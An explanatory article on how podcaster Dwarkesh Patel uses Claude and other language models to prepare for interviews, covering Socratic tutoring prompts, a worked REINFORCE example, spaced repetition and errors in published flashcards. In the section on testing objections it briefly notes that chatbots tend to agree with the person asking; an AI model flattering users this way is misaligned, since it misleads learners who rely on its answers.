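# How Dwarkesh Patel uses Claude as a tutor to prepare for interviews

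## How Patel prepares for an interview and where language models come in

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, where he interviews AI researchers, heads of technology companies, historians, economists and scientists at length. Guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. Patel studied computer science, started the podcast in college, and in 2025 published *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of recent AI, with Gavin Leech. Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things*, an interview about that book, describes him as a host who covers subjects in depth and refuses to simplify for any audience. Much of the podcast is about AI, but Patel said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, that its most popular guest by far was the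 military historian Sarah Paine.

Nobody knows all of those fields, so Patel has to learn a new subject quickly for most guests, and he now uses language models to help. A language model (LLM), such as Anthropic's Claude, is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. A Claude Project is a workspace that keeps uploaded books and papers available in all of its conversations, so a reader can ask about a chapter without pasting it in again. Patel also relies on spaced repetition, which means recalling answers from memory at growing intervals instead of rereading them. A program such as Anki or Mochi usually schedules the reviews.

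### A week or two per guest

Patel (2026) gives the fullest account of the routine in *How I prep for interviews*, an essay dated March 2. Patel first estimates about a week of preparation per interview and, towards the end, a week or two. In the AMA, Patel put it at one to two weeks. Patel chooses guests based on that preparation, and often turns down influential people because the hour of conversation matters less to Patel than the reading beforehand.

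Patel starts by working out what to read. This is easy when the guest is a historian or a scientist, because Patel can read the books and papers on their CV, jotting down questions as he goes. The reading takes many hours but few decisions, since the interview is about the same published work, and the guest has already spent years organizing the subject so that a newcomer can follow it.

Patel had no such reading list for Sutskever, whom he interviewed in November 2025. What to read would depend on what Safe Superintelligence was working on, and Patel didn't know. He adds that the interview would be less interesting if this were known. Orbital data centers, which Patel discussed with Elon Musk in February 2026, were also hard to read up on, because the field is too young to have a textbook. Patel built spreadsheet models and read scattered papers about radiators (in a vacuum, a computer can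 shed heat only by radiating it away) and about sun-synchronous orbits, some of which keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight.

The important difference seems to be whether somebody has written the subject up, rather than whether the subject is AI. In AI often nobody has, but Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to design AI chips at Google, had co-written a book on scaling language models. Patel downloaded it to prepare for an interview in April 2026, according to the sponsor notes on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*.

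Then comes the reading itself, where the danger is getting through a week of material without understanding something basic underneath it. Patel's example is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. In ordinary deep learning, the error is a mathematical function of the network's weights, so an algorithm called backpropagation can calculate how much each weight contributed and adjust it. In RL the reward comes from the environment, which is a separate system, and no formula runs from a given weight to the reward. How, then, does the network know which weights to change? Patel had been reading for days before noticing that this was unclear. (One standard answer is to leave the environment alone: the algorithm works out how each weight affects the probability of the action that the network chose, then pushes that probability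 up or down according to the reward.)

Patel noticed the gap in his understanding before he interviewed Sutton, but he evidently did some of the learning afterward. The Dwarkesh Podcast released the interview on September 26, 2025, and on October 4 it released a follow-up in which Patel reported "a much better understanding of Sutton's perspective now".

Patel also talks to the guest's colleagues. For AI, he talks to researchers regularly. Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, who ask the questions in the AMA, are friends of his and researchers at Anthropic. Patel told them that the podcast's ideas come from a group chat and frequent meetings with them and a few others. Someone who used a language model as he does but had no such friends would be copying only part of his routine, and for AI guests perhaps the smaller part.

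Patel says in the AMA that he prepares in order to write questions, which takes less knowledge than practising in the field would. The 2026 essay describes the aim as knowing enough to draw insights out of an expert without necessarily having them himself. His first question to Pope shows the level he works to. Some AI companies sell a fast mode that delivers text at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Patel asked what causes this mechanically, whether a customer could pay 100 times the price for far more speed, and whether a customer willing to wait for minutes could pay much less.

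Pope used a blackboard to explain two limits. On given hardware, the chips must read all of the model's weights from memory for each step of output, which takes a minimum amount of time no matter how much the customer pays. Serving many users together spreads the cost of that reading, but the chips must still do each user's own calculations, so beyond a certain point waiting longer saves very little.

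Besides reading, Patel writes flashcards and works out a "hot take" to publish or try on a friend. Where the subject allows it, he also codes the key algorithms from scratch.

### The back-and-forth with models

In the 2026 essay, Patel describes spending much of the working day confused about points that experts consider basic, and resolving that confusion with a lot of "pinging back-and-forth with LLMs". Patel asks "Why is that?" when an author has taken a reason for granted, and "What do I read about that?" to get the model's help in finding a curriculum. Patel also tells the model "This paragraph makes no sense to me" and asks for the context needed to understand it. A few times a week, Patel finally understands a point or sees where it fits in the field.

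These prompts are ordinary questions that a student might whisper to a neighbour in a lecture. They depend on the student noticing the confusion first, which took days in the Sutton case, and the questions would not speed that up. The model's knowledge is presumably a limit too. It can explain the published research that Sutskever's work builds on, but it has no access to what Safe Superintelligence keeps private.

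Patel's preparation in 2024 was more tied to one tool. Every (2024), a write-up of his appearance on Dan Shipper's podcast "AI & I", describes how he began by uploading books and academic papers from the guest's field to a Claude Project. He then questioned Claude to learn how the field fits together, because he believed he couldn't ask good questions without understanding that. One of his upcoming guests was David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA.

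Reich came back in May 2026, which allows a rough comparison with his earlier interview. In the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode notes, Patel describes sending each question to several models at once through Cursor, a program made for writing code, and getting better results by comparing the replies than any single model gave. The guest and the field were the same as before, and Patel was still putting questions to models, but he no longer singled out Claude. For Pope, whose episode came out nine days before Reich's, Patel disconnected from the internet and worked through the book with Gemma 4, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop. However, Cursor and Google sponsored these episodes. The sponsor messages are decent evidence that Patel used the tools, but weak evidence about how well they worked.

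### What Patel has said, and when

The record starts in 2023, when Patel interviewed Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for memory and learning. Every credits that conversation with making Patel a strong advocate of spaced repetition. Shipper's interview followed in July 2024. After the AMA, Patel made two guest appearances in the summer of 2025. On Jack Altman's podcast, Uncapped (2025), he discussed whether AI is making people smarter and spent about the last three minutes on interview preparation. On Chris Williamson's "Modern Wisdom", he recommended telling a model to teach like a Socratic tutor. *The Best Prompts To Get The Most Out Of AI*, an automated summary of a clip from the show, includes that instruction. The 2026 essay came next, followed by published flashcards, including 27 on Pope's lecture in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*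 (2026).

| Date | Source | Claude | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interview with Andy Matuschak | The subject is spaced repetition | No, Matuschak studies learning |
| July 2024 | Every, on "AI & I" | Named, with Claude Projects | No, the worked examples are genetics and history |
| March 2025 | Patel, AMA | Only in a question put to Patel, whose answer covers spaced repetition | The questioners are AI researchers, the advice is general |
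| July 2025 | Uncapped | The show notes name no tool | The show notes describe preparation in general |
| Summer 2025 | *The Best Prompts To Get The Most Out Of AI* | Not named | No, the example is human evolution |
| March 2026 | Patel, essay | Not named, "LLMs" throughout | Yes, Sutskever and Sutton |
| April to October 2026 | Published flashcards | Not named, Cursor built one set | Partly: an AI researcher, a chip company's head, and Intel |

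No source here shows Patel using Claude to prepare for an interview with an AI researcher. Patel names Claude when describing preparation for genetics or history, but mentions only "LLMs" or a sponsor's product when describing preparation for AI researchers. Claude was quite possibly among those LLMs, but that is a guess based on combining two accounts made almost two years apart. The closest evidence is a sponsor message of August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast notes, where Patel reports putting a set of AI governance questions to Grok 4.5, OpenAI's Sol and Fable, which is a Claude model. The answers were substantially the same, and Patel preferred Grok because it was faster, cheaper and more concise. The sponsor, Cursor, had helped to make Grok 4.5.

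Patel's statements since then are short. *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (Patel, 2026), published on October 22, links to flashcards on the concepts needed for a visit to an Intel chip factory. A week later, Patel released a video essay based on notes for an interview with the biographer Robert Caro. Preparing for that interview had involved rereading Caro's books on Lyndon Johnson and Robert Moses. On November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a commenter who doubted that Patel had a job that involved using AI every day. Patel said the daily use was real and joked that it was debatable whether podcasting counts as a job, but did not say there which models were involved or how they were used.

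Nearly all of this comes from Patel's own account. The partial exception is the 2024 episode, in which Shipper and Patel spend about twenty-five minutes using Claude live to prepare together for an upcoming interview, so an outsider has seen the method in use. But that was a demonstration for an audience, and Patel's usual work on a difficult paper may look different. Nobody has compared interviews that Patel prepared with models against interviews he prepared without them.

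A further complication is that the 2026 essay appeared on the blog of Mercury, a financial technology company that sponsors the podcast. Mercury sells banking services and has no obvious stake in which language model anyone uses, but it gains from a flattering portrait of someone it pays to advertise with, and its introduction to the essay is full of praise for Patel's rigour. The essay itself dwells on confusion and forgetting, which makes it somewhat more credible. For example, it includes the days Patel spent reading about RL without understanding how its networks learn, which he could have left out to look more impressive.

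Patel has found language models less useful for producing the show than for learning. In 2024 he told Shipper that it had been worth building them into post-production before they were good enough, because the benefits would grow as the models improved. In 2025 he still found them of little use for production, though he valued them for learning. According to the "Modern Wisdom" summary, he rated language models about five out of ten as writers but rarely found a paper that explained its main idea better than a model's summary did.

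Language models have since become a little more useful in production. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thanks a sponsor's product, Grok Bot, for acting as a producer that opens the transcript of a rough cut and matches Patel's notes to the right moments. Two months later, in an unsponsored remark, Patel said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

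## Asking Claude for explanations and being questioned by it

Patel asks language models for explanations, and he tells them to question him until they reach something he doesn't understand. He described the explanations in most detail in July 2024 on "AI & I", where Shipper listed Claude, Claude Projects and a few custom tools as the most important part of Patel's learning kit.

### From uploaded books to an objection

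Patel's first step in 2024 was to upload the guest's books to a Claude Project. This is worth doing even for a well-known book that was probably in the model's training data. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, explained why in his October 17, 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a model answering from memory is often roughly correct about a book, but that its answers are much better if you give it the full chapter. He compared what a model keeps from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its current input to working memory.

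Patel estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For each token in the conversation, it holds about 320 kilobytes of temporary data, roughly 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why uploading a text is useful, though storing more data doesn't necessarily mean understanding more, and the benefit extends only to text that fits into the model's input.

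After loading the texts, Patel asks Claude how the pieces of the field fit together. Some of his questions go beyond the texts. According to Every, he had Claude answer one that the book he was reading didn't discuss. Such an answer has to come from the model's training, so the uploaded copy doesn't help prevent mistakes in it. This is easy to forget in a long conversation, because Claude sounds equally confident whether or not the book covers the subject.

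When something in an author's argument looks wrong to Patel, he puts the objection to Claude to find out whether he has found "a blind spot in their thinking" or is merely "confused by their ideas". If he is confused, Claude can often show it quickly by pointing to the passage where the author deals with the objection. A blind spot is harder to establish. If Claude finds no such passage, the argument may be flawed, or the author may have answered the objection in a paper that Patel didn't upload.

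Patel's reading habits make the test a little riskier. He told Shipper that someone who cares about an author's ideas doesn't need the author's own prose, and can have a model distil the concepts. A reader who works that way may object to a gap in the argument that is really just a step the summary left out. Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking. It would probably be safer to ask for the author's best reply first, and then ask whether the objection still holds.

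Sometimes a reader is both confused and has found a blind spot. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, his second interview with the geneticist David Reich, Patel challenged how Reich's team measures natural selection. The team looks for gene variants that became more or less common over the last 10,000 years, but sets aside changes caused by one population replacing another. Patel asked why replacement shouldn't count if the newcomers' genes helped them take over.

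Reich conceded that population replacement could count as selection, and in some respects probably should. But a migration shifts the whole genome at once, so it can't show which variants selection favoured. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago, almost every variant changed in frequency. Reich's team therefore looks for variants whose frequency slowly shifts in the same direction in many separate populations during the centuries between migrations. Patel had a fair point about what "selection" ought to cover, but had missed why Reich's team leaves replacement out of its statistics. It is unclear whether he tried the objection on a model first. A good answer from a model would have had to separate the question of definition from the statistical one, because it would have been wrong to call the objection simply a "blind spot" or a "confusion".

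Reading this way is slow. Patel said on Auren Hoffman's podcast Summation that he might spend 15 minutes on a single page, with far more of that time spent talking to LLMs than reading the text (the passage appears in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on learning strategies*). He was arguing against reading widely, which he thinks helps people less than they assume.

### When Claude has no good answer

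While preparing for his first interview with Reich, Patel asked Claude a question and got a poor answer. He was pleased, and told Shipper that knowing Claude couldn't answer the question made it "all the more interesting" to ask Reich.

This makes some sense, because a model trained on much of the published literature and given the guest's own papers should be able to answer most questions that have a published answer. If it can't answer one, it may be that only the guest knows the answer, or that nobody does. Patel's listeners can also ask Claude questions, so he has little reason to spend an hour with Reich on those it answers well.

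But a bad answer from Claude is only weak evidence that geneticists have no answer. The relevant paper might be obscure, too recent to be in the model's training data, or missing from the Project. Patel might have phrased the question in a way no geneticist would, so the model didn't connect it to the research that answers it. The question might also rest on a false assumption, which a good reply would have pointed out. And the Claude of July 2024 was far weaker than current models, which could answer some of the questions it couldn't.

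Patel also has to recognise poor answers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and education at the Wharton School, wrote in December 2024 that AI is often most useful to people who are "already expert enough to spot its mistakes", a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. But Patel prepares for guests in fields where he isn't an expert. A vague or evasive reply is easy enough to notice, but a fluent wrong one could persuade him that an open question was settled, and he would drop it from his list.

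That second mistake seems worse to me than the first, if only because nobody would ever find out about it. When Patel asks a guest something the field settled years ago, the guest spends a couple of minutes explaining how, and many listeners didn't know either. So the test is good enough for choosing interview questions, though a doctoral student who used it to choose a thesis topic would be taking a much bigger risk.

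Before Reich's return in 2026, Patel compared several models' replies, which shows when one model lacks something that another has. If all the models fail, that is stronger evidence than a single failure, but not by as much as one might expect from the number of models, because they learned from much of the same text.

An expert is a better check on the model's answers. Karpathy told Patel that he had read a biology paper with ChatGPT, asked it all his "terrible questions", and then sent the whole conversation to someone who had worked on the paper. He wanted to show the researcher what confuses a newcomer, but sharing the conversation also lets an expert correct the model's answers. Patel already talks to his guests' colleagues, so he could easily do the same.

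### Getting the model to ask the questions

Before he interviewed Richard Sutton, Patel took days to notice what he didn't understand about reinforcement learning. A tutor who asks questions might reveal such gaps sooner.

Patel once asked his Twitter followers whether anyone had a great prompt for making a model keep asking "probing questions which reveal how superficial your understanding is" and then help fill in the blanks. The blogger deepakness reproduces the request in *Socratic tutoring*.

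By August 2025 Patel was recommending a two-sentence version, on episode 979 of Chris Williamson's "Modern Wisdom". The first sentence was "Teach this to me like a Socratic tutor." In the second, he told the model not to move on until he had answered the question to its satisfaction. The wording comes from automated summaries, which can garble quotations. The first sentence appears in both summaries.pages.dev's *AI Safety, The China Problem, LLMs & Job Displacement*, which covers the whole episode, and *The Best Prompts To Get The Most Out Of AI*, which covers a clip. The second appears only in the clip summary, so it is less certain, although it fits what Patel had asked for on Twitter.

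Patel also advised asking a narrow question, such as why the human population went through a bottleneck 60,000 years ago, rather than choosing a broad topic like "human evolution." He gave this as general advice about prompting, but it matters particularly for Socratic tutoring, because the tutor needs a question with an answer it can withhold.

The weak point of Patel's version is the word "satisfaction", because it leaves the standard for understanding up to the model, which could set it very low. Mollick replied to Patel's request with a much longer prompt, free for anyone to use, in which he specifies what the tutor should do and when it may stop.

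The tutor begins by asking what the student wants to learn and why, whether the student is at high school, college or professional level, and what the student already knows. It must ask one question at a time and wait for the reply, and it may not explain anything until it has all three answers. The question about level is awkward for someone like Patel, who is a professional but may know almost nothing about ancient DNA, so the tutor has to rely on what he says he already knows.

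Next the tutor breaks the topic into smaller parts and works through them with leading questions and hints, usually ending its turn with another question. It may give explanations, examples and analogies, but not immediate solutions, and it must not give the answer even when the student asks for it. Mollick also rules out asking students whether they understand, because they "may not know if they understand". Patel was in that position with RL, and for several days he would presumably have said that he understood it.

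A tutor holds back answers because the student learns from the attempt. In the passage that Willison quotes, Mollick warns that AI can harm learning when people use it "to skip necessary struggles". Karpathy also holds back answers when he teaches, and thinks it wasteful to present a solution before the student has had a guess. Patel suggested that this works because someone who has tried to solve the problem knows what the options were and what a solution had to achieve, and can then see why only this one does it. But it takes time, and Patel has a week or two per guest, so it would make little sense for him to spend twenty minutes being led towards the meaning of an abbreviation.

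Once the student is improving, Mollick's tutor asks them to explain the idea in their own words, give the underlying principles and some examples, and apply the idea to a new problem. This is a much tougher standard than "satisfaction", but the prompt lets the tutor finish when the student can explain the idea, connect an example to it, or apply it. A model that followed this literally could stop after a good paraphrase, which is the easiest test to pass with a superficial understanding. Anyone borrowing the prompt for Patel's purpose should probably change that "or" to "and".

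deepakness tried the prompt in ChatGPT and was very impressed, and also found that xAI's Grok had a Socratic setting built in. Whether Patel ever used Mollick's prompt is unclear.

### What a tutor could have asked about Sutton

Patel couldn't see how, in reinforcement learning, a reward from the environment changes the network's weights when no formula connects the two. His confusion makes a good test case because the answer is short and he could easily have missed it while reading.

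Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and chooses between two actions. It picks the first with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the second with probability 1 − p, so at θ = 0 each action has a probability of 0.5. The reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The learning algorithm isn't given these rewards in advance and can only try an action and receive its reward.

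It draws the first action and receives 1. The simplest policy-gradient method, usually known as REINFORCE, then updates the weight like this:

new θ = old θ + step size × reward × (derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action)

For the first action, the derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 0 to 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p rises from 0.5 to about 0.512, so the network is slightly more likely to repeat the rewarded action.

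The reward entered this calculation as a plain number, so the only derivative needed was that of the log-probability. The log-probability depends only on the network, so backpropagation can calculate its derivative for one weight or for billions.

This method gives the correct slope on average. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The algorithm can't calculate that slope directly, because doing so requires the rewards for both actions. Half the time it draws the first action, and reward times derivative is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The other half it draws the second, and the product is 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The average is 0.25, the same as the true slope.

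Here are some questions that a tutor could use to expose the gap. They are an illustration, not Patel's transcript.

1. In ordinary deep learning, what does backpropagation need to have before it can adjust a weight?
2. The environment has just returned a reward of 1. If you trace the calculation back from that number towards θ, where do you run out of formulas?
3. Once the network has chosen the first action, the reward is 1 whatever θ is. So what does changing θ change?
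4. Suppose the network had drawn the second action and the environment had paid 1 for it. What would θ and p be after the update?
5. Suppose both actions always pay 1. What happens to θ over many draws?

Someone who has only read about RL can answer the first question but will probably get stuck on the second, as Patel did. The third hints at the solution by bringing up the fact that θ changes how likely the network is to choose the action. The fourth is arithmetic (θ falls to −0.05 and p to about 0.488), but it's hard to get right without understanding the rule.

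The fifth is the new case that Mollick's prompt calls for. The upward and downward pushes on θ cancel on average, so θ moves randomly, with no average trend towards either action. A learner who has memorised "rewarded actions become more likely" will conclude that both actions become more likely, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1.

### Can a model find the gap?

Those questions were easy to write because Patel had already said what he didn't understand. At the start of his week, a tutor would have had only what he told it, perhaps that he knew deep learning and was now reading about RL. It would have had to guess that he was struggling with the overlap between them.

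Karpathy doubted in October 2025 that any model could tutor well. He had been learning Korean, first alone, then in a class of about ten, and finally with a private tutor. After a very short conversation, the tutor understood what he did and didn't know, and from then on gave him material that was never too hard or too easy. He told Patel that no LLM could do that, "not even close". He called ChatGPT an extremely valuable educational product, but said that asking a model questions still felt "a bit like slop". He was starting an education company, Eureka, and planned to build a conventional course first and wait for models good enough to tutor.

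Patel said that he might be the ideal customer for such a tutor, since his job requires him to learn a different subject every week. He said this about two months after recommending the Socratic instruction on "Modern Wisdom", so he evidently didn't think that a two-sentence prompt had already given him that tutor.

A classroom trial a few months later shows some of what a simple Socratic tutor can do. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, describes it in *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses* (2026), on the blog Babies Learning Language. Frank and Noah Goodman teach an introductory course with up to 250 students, who normally write a short response to each reading. Frank and Goodman built an app around Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, and put the assigned reading into its prompt. The app asks open-ended questions for three to five exchanges. Students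 who show enough understanding download the conversation and submit it to a teaching assistant, while the others have to start again.

Sections of the class alternated weekly between the tutor and a written response. In the midterm evaluation, 61% of raters preferred the tutor, 12% thought the two equivalent and 17% thought the tutor worse. Among those who disliked it, a common complaint was that it would pass anyone who was good at "spitting back the article". The phrase "to your satisfaction" has the same weakness, which appeared here even though two experts on cognition had designed the tutor.

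The trial doesn't refute Karpathy, because the students compared the app with a written assignment that Frank considers mostly terrible, while Karpathy was comparing models with an excellent human tutor. Checking whether someone has understood one article is also easier than working out what they are missing in a whole field. The ratings measure what students liked, not how much they learned. On Babies Learning Language, Frank says he wants to run a randomized experiment with tests of knowledge next, and he suspects some of the enthusiasm was for the novelty.

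Karpathy himself had become more optimistic by March 2026. *Andrej Karpathy on the future of education* (Paradžik, 2026) gives a lightly paraphrased transcript of his appearance on the podcast No Priors. Karpathy had written microGPT, a complete program of about 200 lines for training a small language model, and had given up on making a video to explain it because anyone could ask an AI agent instead. He said an agent has infinite patience and can fit the explanation to the learner's ability. He thought he could still explain things slightly better than the agents, but that he was losing the battle.

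Karpathy's tone changed a lot in five months, though he was mostly talking about a different skill. In October he had said that models couldn't work out what a student was missing. In March he said that they could explain almost anything a student asked about. The host's example was a learner who doesn't understand a particular function and asks for it to be explained in three different ways, but that learner already knows which function is the problem. To help a learner who doesn't, Karpathy suggested that the teacher could write the agent a "skill", a set of instructions on what to cover and in what order. For RL, these instructions could include the question of how the reward reaches the weights, and the agent would then ask it whether or not the learner had noticed the gap. But somebody who knows the subject has to write the instructions, and Patel often has trouble finding even a textbook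 on the newest topics in AI.

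## Turning reading into flashcards

Patel can clear up a confusion in minutes with a language model but forget the answer within days, so he turns what he learns into flashcards, each with one question and its answer. In the AMA, he said he regrets having made episodes without spaced repetition, because the insights from them have faded. In 2024 he had Claude write the cards.

### How the schedule works

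Reviewing a card takes a few seconds. The learner reads the question, tries to recall the answer, turns the card over and records whether they got it right. The program then schedules the next review. Gwern's *Spaced Repetition for Efficient Learning* explains why reviews should be far apart. Someone who can study a fact only five times will remember it best if they spread those sessions over days, weeks and months. Doing all five in a day or two wastes most of them, because the memory has barely begun to fade.

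In SM-2, for example, a scheduling rule that Piotr Wozniak wrote for his program SuperMemo in the 1980s, the first review comes after one day and the second six days later. After that, the program multiplies each gap by a factor to get the next. The factor starts at 2.5 and stays there if the learner keeps recalling the answer after a slight hesitation.

| Review | Days since the previous review | Days since first study |
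|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 4 | 38 | 60 |
| 5 | 95 | 155 |

If the learner fails a card on day 60, the next gap is one day instead of 95, then six days, and the gaps grow again from there. Some newer schedulers shorten the gap less. Either way, the learner soon sees hard cards far more often than easy ones.

Psychologists have found that rereading a text helps more in the short term, while recalling it from memory helps more after a few days. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short prose passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later the rereaders recalled more, 81% of the material against 75%, which is partly why rereading feels productive. After two days they recalled less, 54% against 68%, and after a week it was 42% against 56%.

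In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts up to three and a half months later, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap between learning and review depended on how long after the review the test came. For a test a week later, the best gap was about 20 to 40% of that delay, or roughly two days. For a test a year later, it was 5 to 10%, or about three to five weeks. SM-2 doesn't account for when the learner will need a fact, so its schedule isn't ideal for an interview on a fixed date.

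### Why Patel wants the cards now

If Patel makes a card on the first day of a two-week preparation, SM-2 schedules only two reviews before the interview. Spaced repetition may therefore do little for his preparation and be useful mainly in the years afterward.

Patel thinks the opposite. He said in the AMA that flashcards help him remember things over years, but that their main benefit is helping him consolidate a complicated subject while he is still studying it. Without cards, he feels like a general who takes a hill, retreats the next day and has to climb it again.

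The Roediger and Karpicke results make Patel's claim plausible, since the advantage of recall had appeared within two days. But their students were learning short passages, while Patel is talking about subjects in which each idea depends on earlier ones. For example, an early card on Reiner Pope's lecture has the formula for the time a chip spends reading from memory. A later one uses that formula to work out, from the price Google charges for long inputs, how much data its model stores per token. A reader who has forgotten the formula can't follow the later derivation. Patel's claim is still based on his impression of his own learning, and he hasn't said how much time the cards save him.

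### Giving Claude the rules

According to Every, in 2024 Patel copied parts of Andy Matuschak's guide to writing cards into Claude, added the text he was reading, and asked for cards. Claude returned question-and-answer pairs on what he needed to understand, including points that anyone who "totally missed the boat" would fail to grasp. He could then review the pairs in Mochi or Anki. Patel also liked that a model could present the material in another context and quiz him on it.

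The guide Patel copied from, *How to write good prompts* (Matuschak, 2020), is long, and most of it is about a recipe for chicken stock. It starts from the idea that a card (Matuschak calls it a "prompt") is a recurring task for one's future self, so its question should make that person retrieve exactly the knowledge that matters.

If a card asks for all the ingredients of the stock, the learner will remember the carrots one week and the celery the next, and there is some evidence that recalling part of a set weakens the memory of the rest. Matuschak recommends asking about one detail at a time, so the answer is the same at every review. He also tells readers to write more cards than feels natural. Merging five facts into one card doesn't reduce what there is to learn, and an easy card takes only 10 to 30 seconds of review in its whole first year.

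The question must be precise too. "Why do we use bones to make chicken stock?" is meant to prompt the answer that they are full of gelatin, which gives a rich texture, but "because bones are economical" answers it just as well. Matuschak changes it to "How do bones produce a chicken stock's rich texture?" The learner should almost always be able to answer, but only by recalling something from memory. A hint that the missing vegetable rhymes with "parrots" would let someone who had never seen the recipe answer correctly. Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness, and so do long, oddly worded ones, because people learn to recognise the question's wording and give the matching answer without thinking about the subject.

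A concept needs more than a definition. For "stock", Matuschak would also write cards on how it differs from broth, what it does to a dish and when to use it instead of water. He acknowledges that research offers much less specific guidance than this, and that much of his advice comes from writing thousands of cards.

Pasting such rules into a model may not be enough. *In prompt generation, LLMs lack prompt-writing patterns for complex conceptual material* describes brief early trials in which Matuschak found that a general hint wasn't sufficient. He wanted cards that apply a concept from linear algebra to examples, but asking for that didn't work. He had to tell the model to make up a system of equations and ask whether it was in echelon form (a staircase arrangement that makes the system easy to solve). Someone who can give that instruction has already done most of the work of writing the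 card, and a beginner in linear algebra couldn't have given it.

### Cards after the interview

By 2026 Patel was publishing flashcards on a website after some of his technical episodes. On May 15 he released a lecture by Eric Jang, formerly vice president of AI at the robotics company 1X Technologies, on building the Go-playing program AlphaGo from scratch. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* describe the pipeline Patel built for that episode's cards. For each card, an AI agent reads the transcript and screenshots of the blackboard, draws a figure and runs everything through a critic.

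The description is part of a sponsor's message for Cursor, whose software Patel used to build the pipeline. A few lines earlier, Patel links to "the flashcards I wrote to retain the insights". He may have chosen the questions and left the rest to the agent, or he may consider the cards his because he built the pipeline that made them, but it is unclear from the notes which is true. The notes describe the pipeline only for Jang's episode. For Pope's lecture two weeks earlier, Patel says only that he "wrote up some flashcards and practice problems" to help him retain what Pope had taught.

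The agent made the Jang cards from the interview's transcript, so they couldn't have helped Patel prepare for it. They help him remember what Jang taught him, which is a different use from the one in 2024. But the same cards can serve both uses. Pope returned on May 22 to lecture on chip design, and the cards from his April lecture could have helped Patel prepare.

The first card in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* deck is poor by Matuschak's standards. The learner has to describe what happens in each simulation of Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program explores possible continuations of the game before choosing a move. The answer has three steps: descend the tree to an unexplored position, evaluate it, and carry the result back up. No grading button fits someone who remembers only two of them. The question also contains an error. It lists 1,600 simulations per move for AlphaZero, which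 used 800 in training; 1,600 is the figure for its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

### Checking the batch-size card

An error in one of the Pope cards is more instructive because a reader can find it with arithmetic alone. The card is about batch size, B, which is the number of users' sequences that the chips process together. Each sequence gets one new token per pass. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, so only a small fraction of the parameters are active for that token.

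Ignoring the stored context of each conversation, Dwarkesh Podcast gives two times for one step of output:

compute time = B × active parameters / operations per second

memory time = total parameters / memory bandwidth

These are the two limits that Pope explained at the blackboard, and only the compute time grows with the batch. With a small batch the arithmetic finishes early and the chips wait for the weights. The batch is just large enough when the two times are equal:

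B = (operations per second / memory bandwidth) × (total parameters / active parameters)

On modern hardware, the first bracket is about 300 operations per byte. If one-eighth of the parameters are active, the second bracket is 8, so B = 300 × 8 = 2,400. This matches the answer on the card.

In May 2026, however, the question on the card required the learner to show that the batch should be at least 300 times "your sparsity ratio (active / total parameters)", which gives 300 × 1/8 = 37.5. With that batch size, the arithmetic would take one sixty-fourth of the time needed to read the weights, and the chips would be idle for the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast shows that the derivation on the site was still correct in November.

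A reader can catch the mistake without knowing the right formula by asking whether the batch should grow or shrink when fewer parameters are active. It should grow, because each token needs less arithmetic but the chips still have to read just as many weights, so it takes more tokens to keep them busy. The formula in the question makes the batch smaller. Testing it on a model with all its parameters active wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the ratio is then 1 and the right and wrong formulas both give 300.

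The compute and memory formulas each leave out a factor of two, but the omissions cancel, so this isn't another mistake. The compute formula uses one operation per parameter for each token, while other cards in the deck use two, a multiplication and an addition. The memory formula uses one byte per parameter, but weights stored at 16-bit precision take two.

The example contains an error that checking the algebra wouldn't reveal. On the card, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 32 of its 256 experts. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model sends each token to 8 of the 256, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The formula also requires the ratio of total to active parameters, not experts. The report lists 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, a ratio of about 18, so the batch should be about 5,400, more than twice the number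 on the card.

Another answer in the deck did change between May and November. The question is why a smaller batch can't reduce the time per token to zero. In May the answer was that the chips must still load all the *active* parameters, and by November it was the *total* parameters. The new answer matches the memory formula but is right only for large batches. A single token needs just the experts chosen for it, and it takes a few hundred tokens before nearly every expert is used. So the old answer was arguably better for the smallest batch, which is the case the question is about.

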